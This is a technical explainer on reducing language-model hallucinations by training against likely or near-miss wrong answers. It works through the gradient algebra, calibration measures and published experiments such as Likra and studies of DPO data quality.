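# Training language models against their own most plausible errors

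## What counts as a plausible error, and how is a model trained against it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to generate answers. Some of its answers are fluent, specific and false, and researchers usually call these hallucinations. One family of methods for reducing them trains the model to give wrong answers less probability. A wrong answer used in this way is called a negative example, and any false statement could serve as one. In a growing body of work, researchers choose the falsehoods to which the model assigns the highest probability, or those that look most like the truth, on the theory that a model learns little from errors it would never have made.

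### The model as a distribution over answers

At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

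In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.25, Melbourne 0.10 and "I don't know" 0.05. A real model spreads some probability over every possible string, but four answers are enough for this example. If each answer is treated as a single token, its logit can be the logarithm of its probability, which gives −0.51, −1.39, −2.30 and −3.00. Adding the same constant to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The error mass is the total probability on wrong answers, here 0.70. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's error rate in the same way and does not count "I don't know" as an error.

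*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes plausible errors to lopsided training text, which leaves the model with a "high-probability falsehood" and a "low-probability truth". If the text mentions the red shoes of brand A a thousand times more often than the blue shoes of brand B, a model can learn that shoes are red and neglect the brand. Sydney presumably outranks Canberra for a similar reason. Cleaner text would not remove the problem entirely. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, a model fresh from pretraining (the first stage, on a huge body of text) should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of such facts that appear only once in its data.

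The literature uses "plausible error" in two senses, often without distinguishing them. An error can be plausible because the model gives it high probability, or because a judge, human or machine, finds it hard to tell from a correct answer. Sydney as the capital of Australia is plausible in both senses, but an error can easily be plausible in only one. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3. Those answers were likely, but anyone who can count can tell they are wrong. A long proof with one subtle flaw might fool a grader even though the model would almost never have written it. A near miss is an error that is hard to tell from a correct answer because it differs in few but decisive respects. In an example from *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), the question is which substance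 is a compound, the right answer is table salt, and the near miss is salt water.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning uses no negative examples. The developer collects questions with good answers and minimizes the negative log-likelihood of each answer, $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$, where $q$ is the question and $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. The wrong answer Sydney does not appear in this loss, so it can lose probability only as a side effect, when other answers gain. This side effect seems weak for the errors that matter most. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions, accuracy rose only from 60% to 66%, and the likelihood of the tempting wrong answers did not fall much.

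Direct preference optimization, or DPO, brings wrong answers in explicitly. Each training item is a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the rejected answer is the negative example. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

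Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy from before training), so the ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Each gradient descent step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

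"Ranks" here means relative to the reference model. At the start of training both ratios equal one, so every pair has the same weight of one half, whether the rejected answer had probability 0.60 or one in a million. DPO's weighting therefore does not single out likely errors by itself, and whoever assembles the pairs has to do that. In the original recipe, people mark the better of two answers sampled from the reference model, so the rejected answer is at least something the model tended to write. These samples are on-policy only until training changes the model, while answers written by another model are off-policy from the start.

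Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR for short, does away with fixed pairs. The model samples its own answers, a program checks each one (against the known result of a maths problem, say), and training makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average, which spares the developer a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. The resulting score is the advantage:

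$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers the Australian question eight times and says Sydney five times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each Canberra answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every other answer gets −0.58. An "I don't know" would also get −0.58, because a reward that only checks correctness gives it 0.

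The negative examples in RLVR are thus the model's current mistakes, sampled in proportion to their probability, so training penalizes Sydney far more often than Melbourne. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) showed that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to a contrastive loss over the model's own samples, which makes it more similar to DPO than it looks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) split the RLVR objective into a part that rewards correct samples and a part that penalizes wrong ones, so that researchers can study the second alone.

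If no answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to that round of training. With groups of eight, this happens for the Australian question about one time in ten ($0.75^8 \approx 0.10$). The same calculation gives the expected pass@k, where pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On this question the expected pass@1 is 0.25 and the expected pass@8 is 0.90, so a model that is usually wrong can still score well when it has several tries.

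### Where the errors come from

Some developers use the model's own hallucinations as the errors. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, did this with models that describe pictures. They sampled several candidate sentences from the model about an image, used two object detectors to check whether each object mentioned was there, and paired a sentence naming an absent object with one whose objects both detectors had found. They ignored any object the detectors disagreed on.

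In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) generated plausible errors by training a separate model to write maths solutions that read well but end in a wrong answer. In the example they show, a reward model (a network trained to score the quality of solutions) gave the generated error +3.34, the correct solution +3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. These errors are plausible to the reward model, but the model later trained on them might never have produced them itself.

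The third source is reinforcement learning itself, which can make wrong reasoning more likely during training. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, tracked wrong solutions while training a maths model with GRPO. They found that a substantial fraction had become significantly more probable than under the reference model, and they call these overconfident errors.

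### Four things called confidence

That last label uses "confidence" in an unusual way, and at least four quantities go by the name in this literature.

The most direct measure of plausibility is the probability the model assigns to a token or sequence. That probability belongs to one particular wording, which is a problem when an answer can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when the correct option reads "U.S. of A." The same can happen in the Australian example. Suppose the 0.60 for Sydney is split across ten phrasings at 0.06 each, while Canberra has a single phrasing at 0.25. The most probable string is then the correct one, although the model will still output Sydney more often than any other answer.

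Counting how many samples agree avoids this trap, provided that answers with the same meaning count as agreeing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers, group those that imply each other ("Paris" and "It's Paris" go together) and measure how widely the answers are spread across groups. A wide spread reveals arbitrary guesses. The method does not detect an error that the model repeats every time, as the paper acknowledges, so it would miss the error if a model always wrongly answered "Sydney".

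The third quantity is the confidence the model states, as in "I am 90% sure", which mostly seems not to reflect either of the first two. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. Stated confidence is also least able to catch plausible errors. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. The models rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and gave both the same number in 46% of pairs.

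The fourth quantity, the one Xu and colleagues use, is the rise in an answer's log-probability since the reference model:

$$c = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$c$ measures how much an answer's probability has changed since before training, not how high it is now. If Sydney had probability 0.60 before training and still has 0.60, then $c = 0$ and the answer does not count as overconfident, however often the model gives it. A strange answer that has gone from 0.001 to 0.01 has $c = 2.3$ and counts as badly overconfident, though it turns up only once in a hundred samples. So a method that "penalizes confident errors" may penalize quite different answers depending on whether its designers define confidence by probability or by change in probability.

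### Calibration, abstention and honesty

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right. The common measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and adds up the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

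where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If a model claims 90% on a hundred answers and gets seventy right, its ECE is 0.20. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one wrong "Sydney" at 0.60 proves nothing; a calibrated model is wrong on four in ten of its 0.60 answers. And a model that gives 50% to everything and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, though its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad.

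The number also depends on how one measures confidence. Kim and Kang held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Across their twenty combinations of model and dataset, the scores went from mostly too low to uniformly too high. A claim that a training method improved calibration therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt. Stated confidence is more consistently too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions.

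Abstention means saying that one does not know instead of answering. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Both measures are needed because a model can achieve a low selective risk by refusing every difficult question. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models sensibly answered fewer of the incomplete questions, with coverage falling from 98.3% to 66.3%, but selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

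A model is honest, in the narrow sense used here, if what it tells the user about its knowledge matches what it can answer reliably. An honest model abstains or expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and it does not claim ignorance of things it knows. The five models did poorly by this standard. Sadi and colleagues found no hedging in 75.3% of the models' wrong answers.

None of this necessarily improves when accuracy does. Kalai and colleagues compare a model A, which signals uncertainty correctly, with a model B, which is similar but always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, A abstains on the other 40, and B guesses and gets 10 of them right. B scores 70 on an ordinary benchmark and A scores 60. But B also asserts 30 falsehoods while A asserts none, and if B claims full confidence throughout, its ECE is 0.30. Training that turned A into B would appear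 as a ten-point improvement on the benchmark. The GRPO calculation above has the same bias, because it penalizes "I don't know" and "Sydney" equally.

When a method suppresses plausible errors, a fall in those errors is therefore only weak evidence that the model has improved. Suppose training lowers the probability of Sydney from 0.60 to 0.20. The lost 0.40 must move to other answers. If it goes to Canberra, accuracy rises to 0.65. If it goes to "I don't know", accuracy stays at 0.25 but the error mass drops to 0.30. If it goes to Melbourne, the user gets a different wrong city and the error mass stays at 0.70.

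## Why might tempting errors teach more than obvious ones?

### A short history

The idea is much older than language models. In his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Patrick Winston presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe one of its lessons in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The teacher shows the program an arch, and it stores a network of relations between the blocks. The teacher then shows it a scene in which the two uprights touch and tells it that this is not an arch. Contact between the uprights is the main difference from the stored network, so the program adds a rule against it. In the third scene nothing supports the top block, and the program adds the rule that the uprights must support it.

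Winston called these failed arches near misses. In a lecture for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Learning*, he points out that the student learns "something definite from a single example". This works only because the near miss closely resembles an arch. A heap of blocks differs from an arch in so many ways that the program could not identify which difference mattered.

Winston's errors are plausible because they look like correct examples. Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002) uses errors that are plausible in the other sense, because the model assigns them high probability. To make real data more probable, training had to raise the scores of real examples and lower the scores of "fantasy data", samples from the model itself. Fair samples were slow to produce and very noisy, so Hinton started from a real example, altered it by running the model for one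 step, and used the altered copy as the negative. The copy shows how the model would distort that example, and it stays close enough to the original to remove much of the noise, as matched pairs do in a clinical trial.

The textbook chapter *Confronting the Partition Function* notes that researchers often call such samples "hallucinations" and generally take them as the model's "incorrect beliefs about the world". It also describes two ways the approach can fail. Negative samples that start from real data may never reach an error that is likely under the model but unlike anything in the data. If training moves too fast, a model of handwritten digits might produce only 7s at one step, then only 9s at the next, after training makes 7s less likely.

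In computer vision, the same idea became hard negative mining, which Hamdan and Yuret trace to a 2008 object detector by Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues. The developer runs a partly trained detector over images, collects the background patches it mistakes for the object, and trains it on those. Some negatives may actually be positives, a risk that *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* discusses. Mining probably increases this risk, because an item that scores very high but is labelled "wrong" may well be mislabelled.

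Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019 to stop language models from generating dull and repetitive text. It gives the model explicit negatives by adding a penalty of $-\log(1 - \pi(v))$ for each unwanted token $v$.

### What the gradient does to a likely error

The main theoretical reason for preferring likely errors comes from the gradient of the log-likelihood. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer. By the definition of the softmax,

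$$\log \pi(y^*) = z_{y^*} - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u)$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit $z_v$ is $\exp(z_v) / \sum_u \exp(z_u)$, which is just $\pi(v)$. So

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y^*)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y^*] - \pi(v)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y^*]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Training on a correct answer raises its logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. In the Australian example, Canberra gets a push of +0.75, Sydney −0.60, Melbourne −0.10 and "I don't know" −0.05. Sydney takes 80% of the downward push. A wrong answer with a probability of one in a million gets a push of one millionth, so for practical purposes it drops out of the sum.

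The unlikelihood penalty has the same property, since the derivative of $\log(1 - \pi(v))$ with respect to $z_v$ is $-\pi(v)$. DPO does not, because all its pairs start with the same weight and the normalizing sums cancel between the chosen and rejected answers. But lowering an error's logit by a given amount still raises the correct answer's probability more when the error is likely. If Sydney's logit falls by one and the other logits stay fixed, Canberra's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The same drop in Melbourne's logit raises it only to 0.27.

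The full sum sometimes requires too much computation. A retrieval system may have to pick one entry out of millions, so developers sample a few wrong entries and apply the softmax to those plus the correct one. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Zhang and Stratos, 2021) treats this shortcut as a biased estimate of the full gradient. The bias comes from the difference between an entry's true probability and its probability in the small softmax. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that drawing the wrong entries from the model's own distribution reduces the bias.

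The Australian example is small enough to work this out by hand. The table compares the full gradient with the average result of using a single negative, chosen from the three other answers either at random or in proportion to their probability.

| Answer | Full gradient | One random negative | One negative drawn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.75 | +0.39 | +0.61 |
| Sydney | −0.60 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
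| Melbourne | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| "I don't know" | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Training with random negatives pushes the model away from the wrong answer "Sydney" well under half as much as it should. Drawing the negatives from the model itself nearly restores the full push, but makes the small terms somewhat less accurate.

The implication of this for a language model is less clear, because a language model does not need the shortcut. Its softmax covers the entire vocabulary at every step, so supervised fine-tuning on "Canberra" already pushes Sydney down more than any other wrong answer, even if no one names Sydney as an error. On this argument alone, explicit negatives seem redundant.

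But logits do not move independently, because they all depend on the same network weights, and similar answers probably depend on those weights in similar ways. Suppose that any weight change that raises one city's logit raises the other cities' logits by 90% as much. The gap between Canberra and Sydney then widens at a tenth of the speed the formula predicts. On questions outside the training set, nothing directly lowers the tempting answer's logit either. The model may learn to answer in the style of a geography quiz, which raises Sydney's logit as much as Canberra's. Whether explicit negatives do better is an empirical question.

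### The Likra experiment

Hamdan and Yuret tested this with a design that separates the effect of wrong answers from that of right ones. They trained two LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen network) on the science questions of the ARC benchmark. The positive adapter learned from questions with correct answers. The negative adapter learned from questions with wrong answers, which they picked at random from each question's own multiple-choice options. Both adapters used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the negative adapter actually learned to give wrong answers. The combined system, which they call Likra for "likelihood ratio", scores each option by subtracting one log-likelihood from the other:

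$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_+(a \mid q) - \log \pi_-(a \mid q)$$

Suppose the positive adapter gives Sydney a probability of 0.50 and Canberra 0.35, while the negative adapter gives Sydney 0.70 and Canberra 0.10. Sydney then scores −0.34 and Canberra +1.25. Likra picks Canberra, although the positive adapter alone would have picked Sydney.

Mistral-7B answered 60.0% of 1,172 test questions correctly before training, 66.3% after training on correct answers alone, and 81.2% with the negative adapter added. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 52.2% to 54.9% with correct answers alone and to 73.2% with Likra. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, Mistral-7B went from 83.2% to 84.7% with correct answers alone and to 96.3% with Likra.

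Most of the gain came from increasing the negative examples from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points in only eight more training steps. Each doubling of the correct examples added less than one point on average. The positive adapter was almost dispensable, since the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced it with the untrained model.

They then varied the type of wrong answer. Near misses were other options from the same question, such as "salt water" for the question about compounds. Irrelevant answers came from different ARC questions ("reduce the energy requirements"), and unrelated ones came from HellaSwag ("is playing the piano"). Near misses helped most and unrelated answers least, as Winston would have predicted. But Likra still reached about 70% with unrelated answers, above the 66.3% from correct answers alone.

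To see why, Hamdan and Yuret measured how the likelihood of each kind of answer changed on the test questions. The positive adapter left the most tempting wrong option almost as likely as before. The negative adapter made tempting wrong options much more likely and correct answers less likely, although its fine-tuning had included no correct answers. Wrong answers to a few hundred questions can hardly have taught the model the science it needed for the test. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had this knowledge, but that the probability it gave to plausible alternatives hid it.

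That last point seems right, but the model could have benefited without using scientific knowledge. People write the wrong options in a test, and their habits may leave traces, perhaps in the length or phrasing of an option. A negative adapter that learned to recognize these traces would improve the score without separating true from false. The irrelevant answers partly control for this because they are also wrong options from ARC and have the same general style. If style explained the whole improvement, they should have worked as well as the near misses, but they worked less well.

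The control does not cover traces that appear only in the relation between a question and its wrong options, such as a distractor that reuses a word from the question. It would help to score the options with the question removed, and to train the negative adapter on one benchmark and test it on another. Hamdan and Yuret did neither, so distractor style may still account for part of the gain.

The 70% from unrelated answers needs a separate explanation, since "is playing the piano" doesn't reflect how people write science tests. A negative adapter trained on mismatched answers may mostly measure how common a phrase is, regardless of the question. Subtracting this would remove the advantage of common wordings, a problem that Holtzman and colleagues described in GPT-3. They correct for it in a similar way, by dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question. If so, about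 ten of the 21 points that Likra gained over the untrained model could have little to do with learning from errors.

Likra is also fairly different from the training methods in use. Its two-adapter design makes it hard to generate text with, so Hamdan and Yuret recommend it for scoring existing answers. A multiple-choice test also can't show where the probability taken from a wrong answer goes when a model writes freely. With four fixed options, any system that marks down the three wrong ones must pick the right one, but a model that writes freely can always produce an answer outside those four.

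Hamdan and Yuret picked their near misses at random from the wrong options, without checking which ones Mistral-7B assigned high probability. Their ranking therefore supports the gradient argument about probability less than it supports Winston's idea that errors resembling the truth teach more.

### The case for better correct answers

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about preference training. They find that the chosen answers matter most and the rejected ones matter fairly little. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to rank five responses of different quality to each prompt. They then trained with DPO, first keeping the best response as the chosen one and varying the rejected one, then keeping the worst as the rejected one and varying the chosen one. The table gives their results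 on the larger of two datasets. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's replies to a reference system's, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
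| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, changing the chosen response made a difference of 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of 2.9. Stronger evidence against the near-miss theory is that the rejected responses closest in quality to the chosen ones gave the lowest AlpacaEval score in their group, and the obviously bad ones gave the highest. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and varied how much worse the rejected ones were. This moved the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses and keeping the quality gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 to 8.7.

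These results are evidence against the strong claim that near misses always teach more. They do not refute the narrower claim about tempting falsehoods, because "quality" here is a reward model's score for a chat reply. A high-quality rejected response may be true and only slightly less helpful than the chosen one, so it may contain no error to learn from. The score also does not measure how likely the model was to write the response, which the gradient argument depends on.

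Pan and colleagues back up their experiments with theory. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers sampled from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving only $\pi_w$. The model then learns to imitate the chosen answers, so their quality limits how good its own answers can be.

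But the same formula also shows how likely errors can help. Suppose the chosen answer is Canberra in 80% of pairs and, because annotators make mistakes, Sydney in the other 20%. If the rejected answers come from the reference model, its preference for Sydney cancels out and Canberra ends at 0.80. If the rejected answers are spread evenly over all four options, that preference remains and Canberra reaches only 0.63 ($0.8 \times 0.25$ against $0.2 \times 0.60$). In this example, drawing rejected answers from the reference model removes its earlier preference, although it doesn't raise the ceiling.

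A second theorem concerns training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model. When $\beta$ is small, this nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a term that keeps the model close to the reference. The reason is that the average gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ over the model's own samples is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

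Lowering the probability of every response in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect. The experimental results are consistent with this. On the larger dataset, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8, and the two differed by less than a point on the other benchmarks.

This is not a serious problem for training on a model's own errors, because those methods don't reject every sample. In the setting that Pan and colleagues analyse, the model's correct answers are rejected along with the wrong ones, whereas a method with a correctness check rejects only the wrong ones. The sum over wrong answers alone no longer cancels and equals the gradient of the error mass, so penalizing those samples lowers the error mass directly, at least on average and for small steps. The theorem is therefore a reason for developers to check that their negatives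 are wrong, but not a reason to stop using negatives.

Pan and colleagues also found some benefit from training a model against its own responses. When they used these as the rejected responses in 10% of the data and kept the quality of the chosen responses high, scores rose from 34.5 to 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat, and from 80.8 to 82.2 on GSM8K, which tests maths. The AlpacaEval gain is larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected responses, which fits the view that the source of a rejected response matters more than how bad it is. That gain shrank to about two points when the chosen responses were poor. With high-quality chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to hallucination, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

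## Where does probability go when one wrong answer is pushed down?

When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, the total probability of the other answers rises by the same amount. If each answer has its own logit that training can adjust freely, simple algebra shows how the lost probability is split. Real language models are more complicated, but even in this simple case, pushing down one wrong answer can make the correct answer less likely and the model wrong more often.

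### One step against one answer

Let $y$ be the wrong answer, and write $p_v$ for $\pi(v)$. In vector form, the log-likelihood gradient derived earlier is $e_y - p$, where $p$ lists all the probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in the place of $y$ and 0 everywhere else. To lower $\log p_y$, training takes a step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,(e_y - p)$$

The logit of $y$ falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and the logit of every other answer $v$ rises by $\eta\,p_v$. In the Australian example, a step against Sydney lowers Sydney's logit by $0.40\eta$. It raises Canberra's by $0.25\eta$, Melbourne's by $0.10\eta$ and that of "I don't know" by $0.05\eta$.

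A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because only the differences between logits matter. For a small step, an answer's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change, where each answer counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\Delta \log p_v = \Delta z_v - \sum_u p_u\,\Delta z_u$$

With the step above, the average change comes to $\eta(S - p_y)$, where $S = \sum_u p_u^2$. So for every answer other than $y$,

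$$\Delta \log p_v = \eta\,(p_v + p_y - S)$$

$S$ is the chance that two independent samples from the model give the same answer. It is close to 1 for a model that nearly always gives the same answer and close to 0 for one that spreads its probability over many answers. In the example it is $0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.435$.

An alternative therefore gains only if its probability exceeds $S - p_y$. $S$ is an average of the answers' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest. If $y$ is the model's most likely answer, the threshold is zero or less and every alternative gains. If $y$ is unlikely, the threshold is close to $S$, and only answers more probable than that gain. The model's most likely answer is always above the threshold, unless it is $y$. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) derives the same threshold, which it calls the "watershed", for a different kind of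 training, in which a larger model scores a smaller model's samples.

The table gives the changes in log-probability, all to be multiplied by $\eta$.

| Answer | Probability before | Step against Sydney | Step against Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | −0.235 | +0.265 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | +0.415 | −0.085 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | +0.265 | −1.235 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | +0.215 | −0.285 |

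Multiplying each change by the answer's probability gives the amount of probability that moves. The step against Sydney takes $0.141\eta$ from it. Canberra receives 74% of this, Melbourne 19% and "I don't know" 8%. Canberra, the leading alternative, gets more than the 62.5% it would have received if the three had shared the amount in proportion to their probabilities.

The step against Melbourne has a worse result. Melbourne's probability falls by $0.124\eta$, but Sydney's rises by $0.159\eta$, and the difference comes from Canberra and "I don't know". The error mass rises by $0.036\eta$, so the model is wrong more often even though the developer correctly identified a wrong answer and made it rarer.

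An answer can also gain probability at first and lose it later. After five steps against Sydney with $\eta = 1$, Sydney is down to 0.004 and Canberra is up to 0.93. "I don't know" rises from 0.050 to 0.064 after two steps, then falls to 0.016 as Sydney becomes rare and the threshold climbs. The correct answer ends up on top only because Canberra started in second place. If Melbourne had started at 0.25 and Canberra at 0.10, the same five steps would have produced a model that answers "Melbourne" 93% of the time, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. A method that keeps sampling fresh errors would soon start to penalize Melbourne as well, whereas a fixed dataset that lists only Sydney as wrong would not.

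### Three losses compared

The step above is gradient ascent on the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which lowers $\log p_y$. A developer can instead lower $p_y$ itself, as reinforcement learning does when it maximizes expected reward, or raise $\log(1 - p_y)$, as the unlikelihood penalty does. By the chain rule, all three move the logits in the same direction, $-(e_y - p)$. They differ only in the factor that multiplies this direction, which is 1 for the log-likelihood, $p_y$ for expected reward and $p_y/(1-p_y)$ for unlikelihood. At any given moment, they therefore split the lost probability in the same way, but the sizes of their updates can be very different.

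| Loss | Push on the suppressed logit | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.10$ | $p = 0.60$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | $1 - p$ | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Expected reward | $p(1 - p)$ | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood | $p$ | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Only unlikelihood pushes strongly on an error near certainty. At $p = 0.99$, the push from expected reward or the log-likelihood loss is about a hundred times smaller. Expected reward and unlikelihood push only weakly on rare errors, while the log-likelihood loss pushes hardest on them. This is unfortunate because pushing down a rare error moves probability to the model's favourite answer.

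Zhu and colleagues, who derived the $p(1-p)$ push for their training on wrong answers alone, consider it an advantage that the push is weak when the model is nearly certain of a token. Most such tokens in a wrong solution are ordinary grammar or standard phrasing, and penalizing them strongly could damage what the model learned in pretraining. This seems right for grammar, but the push is just as weak against a false claim to which the model assigns 99% probability.

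In reinforcement learning, the factor $p$ comes from sampling. When the model produces a wrong answer, the first update on that sample pushes the answer's logit down in proportion to $1 - p$, as the log-likelihood loss does. The model produces the answer a fraction $p$ of the time, so the average push is proportional to $p(1-p)$. But the pushes are uneven. An error with probability 0.001 appears about once in a thousand samples, and then gets nearly the full push, with the same effects on the other answers as before.

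Averaging over samples also changes what happens to Melbourne. Suppose training penalizes every sampled answer except Canberra, including "I don't know", and gives no reward for Canberra. On average, Canberra's log-probability rises by $0.234\eta$ and Sydney's falls by $0.104\eta$. Melbourne and "I don't know" gain slightly, by $0.021\eta$ and $0.034\eta$, although training penalizes both. Sydney makes up six in ten samples, so penalizing it raises the other two by more than their own penalties lower them.

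These formulas help clarify a disagreement in the literature. Under expected reward, a penalty on $y$ raises every other logit in proportion to $p_y p_v$. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that penalizing wrong answers preserves diversity, because alternatives gain according to the probabilities the model already assigns them. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same expression but concludes that negative feedback causes "irreversible collapse", because the dominant answer gains most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) likewise proves that the top-ranked alternative's logit rises most.

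Both conclusions can be true because they concern penalties on different answers. Penalizing the dominant answer raises the probability of every alternative and spreads the distribution out, while penalizing a rare answer concentrates it. The change in logits alone doesn't distinguish these cases. In the step against Melbourne, for example, Canberra's logit rises by $0.25\eta$ but its probability falls.

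### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this concentration of probability on the favourite answer the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the suppressed class always loses probability and the most likely of the other classes always gains it. Their proof compares the exact probabilities before and after the training step, so it holds for large steps too.

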